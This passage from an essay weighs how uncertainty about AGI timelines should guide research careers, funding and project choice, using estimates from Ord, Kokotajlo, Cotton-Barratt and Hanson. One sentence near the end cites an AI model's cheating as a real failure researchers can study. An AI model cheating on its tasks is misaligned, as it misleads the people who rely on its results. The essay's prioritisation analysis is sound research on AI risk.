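Both authors ranked 2035 highest. They thought early arrival made a seizure of power more likely, while late arrival gave authoritarian governments more influence. On these figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. (The first author's figure for 2045 appears to be a slip, since the four guesses multiply to 0.16, but the ranking stays the same.)

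The numbers are very rough. The authors' estimates differ by a factor of three to five at every date, and they admit that they could easily have ranked 2027 first on another day. Their practical advice depends less on the numbers. They suggest that experienced researchers who can start immediately lean towards early arrival, because skilled people are scarcer than money in a short race. They suggest that funders lean towards 2035, since organisations need time to grow before they can use large sums well. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, assuming humans keep control, they suggest leaning towards 2045, because that assumption is more likely to hold if AGI comes late.

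Forethought leaves aside the probabilities of the dates, and including them can reverse the advice. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by two points if AGI arrives before 2029, and by one point if it arrives between 2031 and 2038. The first author's values for 2027 and 2035 then give leverage of 0.42 and 0.27. Kokotajlo's March forecast gives the first period 28% and the second a little over 20%, so multiplying probability by leverage gives the early period about twice the weight. Ord gives them roughly 10% and 30%, which gives the later period about twice the weight. The comparison is rough because Ord and Kokotajlo forecast different milestones, but it shows that two people who agree about leverage can still choose opposite careers.

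### Projects that take years

Some valuable work can't pay off quickly. Ord's examples include founding a research field, writing a book, completing a doctorate and rising through a government department. A simple way to compare such a project with a faster one is

expected value = value if finished in time × chance that AGI arrives later

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, sell to a publisher, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value. The table shows how much of their value projects of different lengths keep if they start in March 2026.

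| Project pays off by | Share kept, Ord's forecast | Share kept, Kokotajlo's March forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Over 90% | 90% |
| Early 2029 | 90% | 72% |
| Early 2031 | 80% | A little under 50% |
| Early 2037 | A little over 50% | 24% |

Under Kokotajlo's forecast, a five-year project must be worth roughly twice as much as a one-year project to be an equally good choice, compared with at most 1.25 times as much under Ord's. The November update implies a much steeper discount for delay. It puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, so a project that pays off at the end of 2027 keeps only 35 to 65% of its value, and slower projects keep less.

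Slow projects can often be at least twice as valuable as faster ones. Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched the charity Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord almost didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, and he now considers it one of the best things he has done. But Ord chose these examples knowing they had succeeded, and most new organisations and books achieve far less. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

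The formula also gives a project no value until it finishes. A five-year research programme usually publishes results along the way, so it loses less than the table suggests.

Training is a common case in which both probability and leverage matter. Suppose someone can either start work in January 2027 and produce one unit a year, or train for two years first and then produce 1.5 units a year. The table assumes that AGI arrives in the middle of each period, or in 2040 if it comes after January 2037, and that work done after it arrives doesn't count.

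| Arrival | Probability | Output if working immediately | Output if training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | 1 | 0 |
| Next term | 35% | 4 | 3 |
| The one after | 13% | 8 | 9 |
| Later | 24% | 13 | 16.5 |
| Average | | 5.84 | 6.18 |

Training scores slightly higher than working immediately when every period has the same leverage. If work that helps with arrival in the current term counts triple, working immediately scores higher, 6.40 to 6.18. The two are equal when that work counts about 2.2 times as much, which is well within the range people argue about. Someone in this position could reasonably choose either, and their aptitude for the training probably matters more than another estimate of AI timelines.

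### The best order for different kinds of work

Earlier researchers asked a related question about how to spread work over decades when the danger still seemed far away. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), began with nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will be useful. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that developers chose another kind, that other people would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Waiting gives better information, so direct research tends to be worth more when done later.

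Changing direction, acquiring skills and making an organisation more efficient all help more the sooner they happen. Recruitment also benefits from an early start because it can grow exponentially, and Ord thought an hour spent on it might produce a hundred hours of later work. So does research with serial depth, meaning that one stage has to end before the next can begin. Ord was least sure how much serial depth mattered.

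Ord concluded that the field should spend the next decade mainly on strategy, skills and growth, and then turn to direct research. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that growth could be worth ten times as much. He allowed for some early research to test whether a risk was credible and to attract academics. In 2014, surveyed experts gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040. The decade has passed and forecasts have moved earlier, so his reasoning now supports much more direct research than it did then.

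Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this reasoning into two models. He compared work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Nobody knew how hard either safety problem was, so he assumed the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the total.

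In the first model, work done today doesn't affect how much other people do. The value of early-arrival work divided by the value of late-arrival work is

p(early)/p(late) × n(early)/n(late) × r(late)/r(early)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n measures how well today's work suits it, and r is the total effort it will ever receive. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product, 3.3, implies that extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

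The second model assumes that effort grows exponentially and that today's work contributes to that growth. Raising the total by 1% now therefore keeps it 1% higher until AI arrives, however long that takes. Future effort drops out of the formula, so the value of early-arrival work relative to late-arrival work is p(early)/p(late) × h(late)/h(early), where h is the effort people have made so far. With a median of 3 for the second ratio, the result is 0.66, so late-arrival work is about 1.5 times as valuable.

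Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay in between. He warned that estimates varied a lot from person to person. Combining all the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153. His conclusion that neither kind of work is thousands of times better than the other holds up, but his estimate of which is better was close to a guess.

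The probabilities have changed a lot since 2015. Ord now gives about even odds of transformative AI before 2038, which would raise the first ratio from 0.22 to about 1. If the other medians still held, the models would give 15 and 3, and both would favour early arrival. But the field has also done much more work aimed at early arrival. Under the second model, the two kinds of work become equally valuable once they have received equal effort, which may be soon. The first model would still favour early arrival unless the late problem received less total effort in the end than the early one, which is unlikely because people would have decades longer to work on it.

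### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson thinks most of this work should wait. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he argues that people have usually learned to control a technology by studying how it does concrete tasks, and that money invested today will pay for far more analysis once those details are known. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he agrees that AI will eventually deserve a fair amount of effort, but objects to making that effort before anyone knows how AI systems will be built, sold and fitted into the economy.

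Hanson's argument depends on gradual progress. If many competing companies sell AI systems of similar ability, a taxi firm whose scheduling system stops sending cars will notice and replace it. Owners already face the risk that managers or generals will seize control, and Hanson thinks the usual safeguards, such as competition and liability insurance, mostly work. He thinks early effort would make sense if one team might suddenly build a system that overpowers all the others. He considers that very unlikely, because big jumps in small areas of technology tend to average out across a broad field. He doesn't mind small groups studying the possibility, but he is puzzled by people who reject it and still call AI risk urgent.

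Under Kokotajlo's March forecast, a fund that saves its money until January 2033 has a 37% chance of spending it before TED-AI arrives. If the money is useless afterwards, each dollar would have to do roughly 2.7 times as much good in 2033 as it would today for waiting to break even. Investment returns alone would have to reach about 18% a year for six years, which is implausible. Better knowledge could make up the difference, though. If research in 2033 were ten times as well targeted, as Ord's 2014 essay suggests it could be, waiting would be clearly better.

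Hanson would reject the assumption that the fund has to sit idle. According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of the same interview, he expects to see concrete signs of trouble before it is too late. Suppose there is an even chance that such signs would let the fund spend its money effectively before an early arrival. The chance of spending in time then rises to 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5, or 69%, and waiting only has to make each dollar about 1.5 times as useful to break even.

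*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* answers Hanson's puzzle about people who expect gradual progress. It addresses the claim that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and much less on time. AI might take years to displace humans, but those years could still be too few to solve alignment from scratch, and by then companies might earn too much from AI to stop using it. Whether resources matter more than time depends largely on how many stages of the research must be done in sequence. Saving money for later makes sense if ten thousand researchers could do in one year what a hundred do in a century, but if each stage has to wait for the one before, no amount of later spending can make up for the lost years.

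Hanson's case, like Ng's objection that safety research is premature, has weakened because researchers now have real failures to study, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. By Hanson's standard, this justifies more spending than in 2022, at least on failures that people can already observe.

### A whole field and one person

Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption also shows why a field should divide its effort while most of its members shouldn't. Imagine 100 researchers, a 30% chance of early arrival and a 70% chance of late arrival, with the two problems equally hard. If x people work on early arrival, the field maximises

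0.3 ln x + 0.7 ln(100 − x)

The maximum is at x = 30, so the best split assigns researchers to each date in proportion to its probability. If only 10 people work on early arrival, the next person does nearly four times as much good there as on late arrival (0.3/10 against 0.7/90). If 50 people already do, the next person does more than twice as much good on late arrival. Which date is more neglected depends on how many people already work on each, so it can change within a few years even if AI timelines stay the same.

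Nobody has a reliable count of how many people are working on early and late arrival dates. Ord believes that governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against it, and may even be betting on it, but says he can't be sure without knowing the full portfolio of work. A survey of who is working on which dates would be inexpensive and could redirect many careers, so it passes the test for a study worth funding.

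Individuals don't need to copy the field's proportions. Even when only 10 researchers work on early arrival, someone who is five times better at building institutions than at technical research should build institutions, because a fivefold advantage outweighs a fourfold difference in need. Ord wants the field to cover every plausible date, while each person works where they can contribute most. He objects only when people treat their own choice of date as certain and want everyone else to choose the same one.

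Funders lie between these two cases, since each controls part of the total and has to guess what the others will do. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* avoids this difficulty by assuming that a single funder controls all the money and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. A real funder who followed such a schedule could overspend on preparing for early arrival if others did the same.

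One reader of Ord's essay agreed with him about broad distributions but still thought most people should aim at early arrival, partly because such work should remain fairly useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival seems to carry over less well if AGI comes early. For example, if an early project is worth 1 when AGI comes early and 0.5 when it comes late, and a late project is worth 0 when AGI comes early and 1 when it comes late, then the early project is better whenever early arrival has more than a one-third chance. If nothing carried over, that threshold would be one-half. Another reader doubted that acting on early dates does so little harm if AGI comes late, because AI companies use the claim that AGI is coming soon to justify pushing ahead.

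People also choose dates according to how they expect to feel afterwards. Ord admits there is a one-in-five chance that his book would come out too late and he would feel foolish, but he argues that this wouldn't make the decision a mistake. Suppose the book is worth 10 if it is in time and nothing otherwise, while a quick project is worth 4 either way. The book is then worth 8 on average. A writer overtaken by AGI will remember the wasted years, while someone who chose the quick project and would have had time for the book may never think about what they lost, even though they lost 6 and the writer lost only 4. Minimax regret, which counts both losses, also favors the book here.

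Cotton-Barratt noticed that fear of embarrassment also pushed people the other way. In 2015, when AGI seemed distant, someone who spent 20 years preparing for early AI would most likely have looked silly at the end, and he suspected that this kept people from doing enough of that work. Now that AGI seems close, the same fear discourages work on late arrival. In both cases it steers people towards the date that is already popular, where an extra person is likely to add the least.
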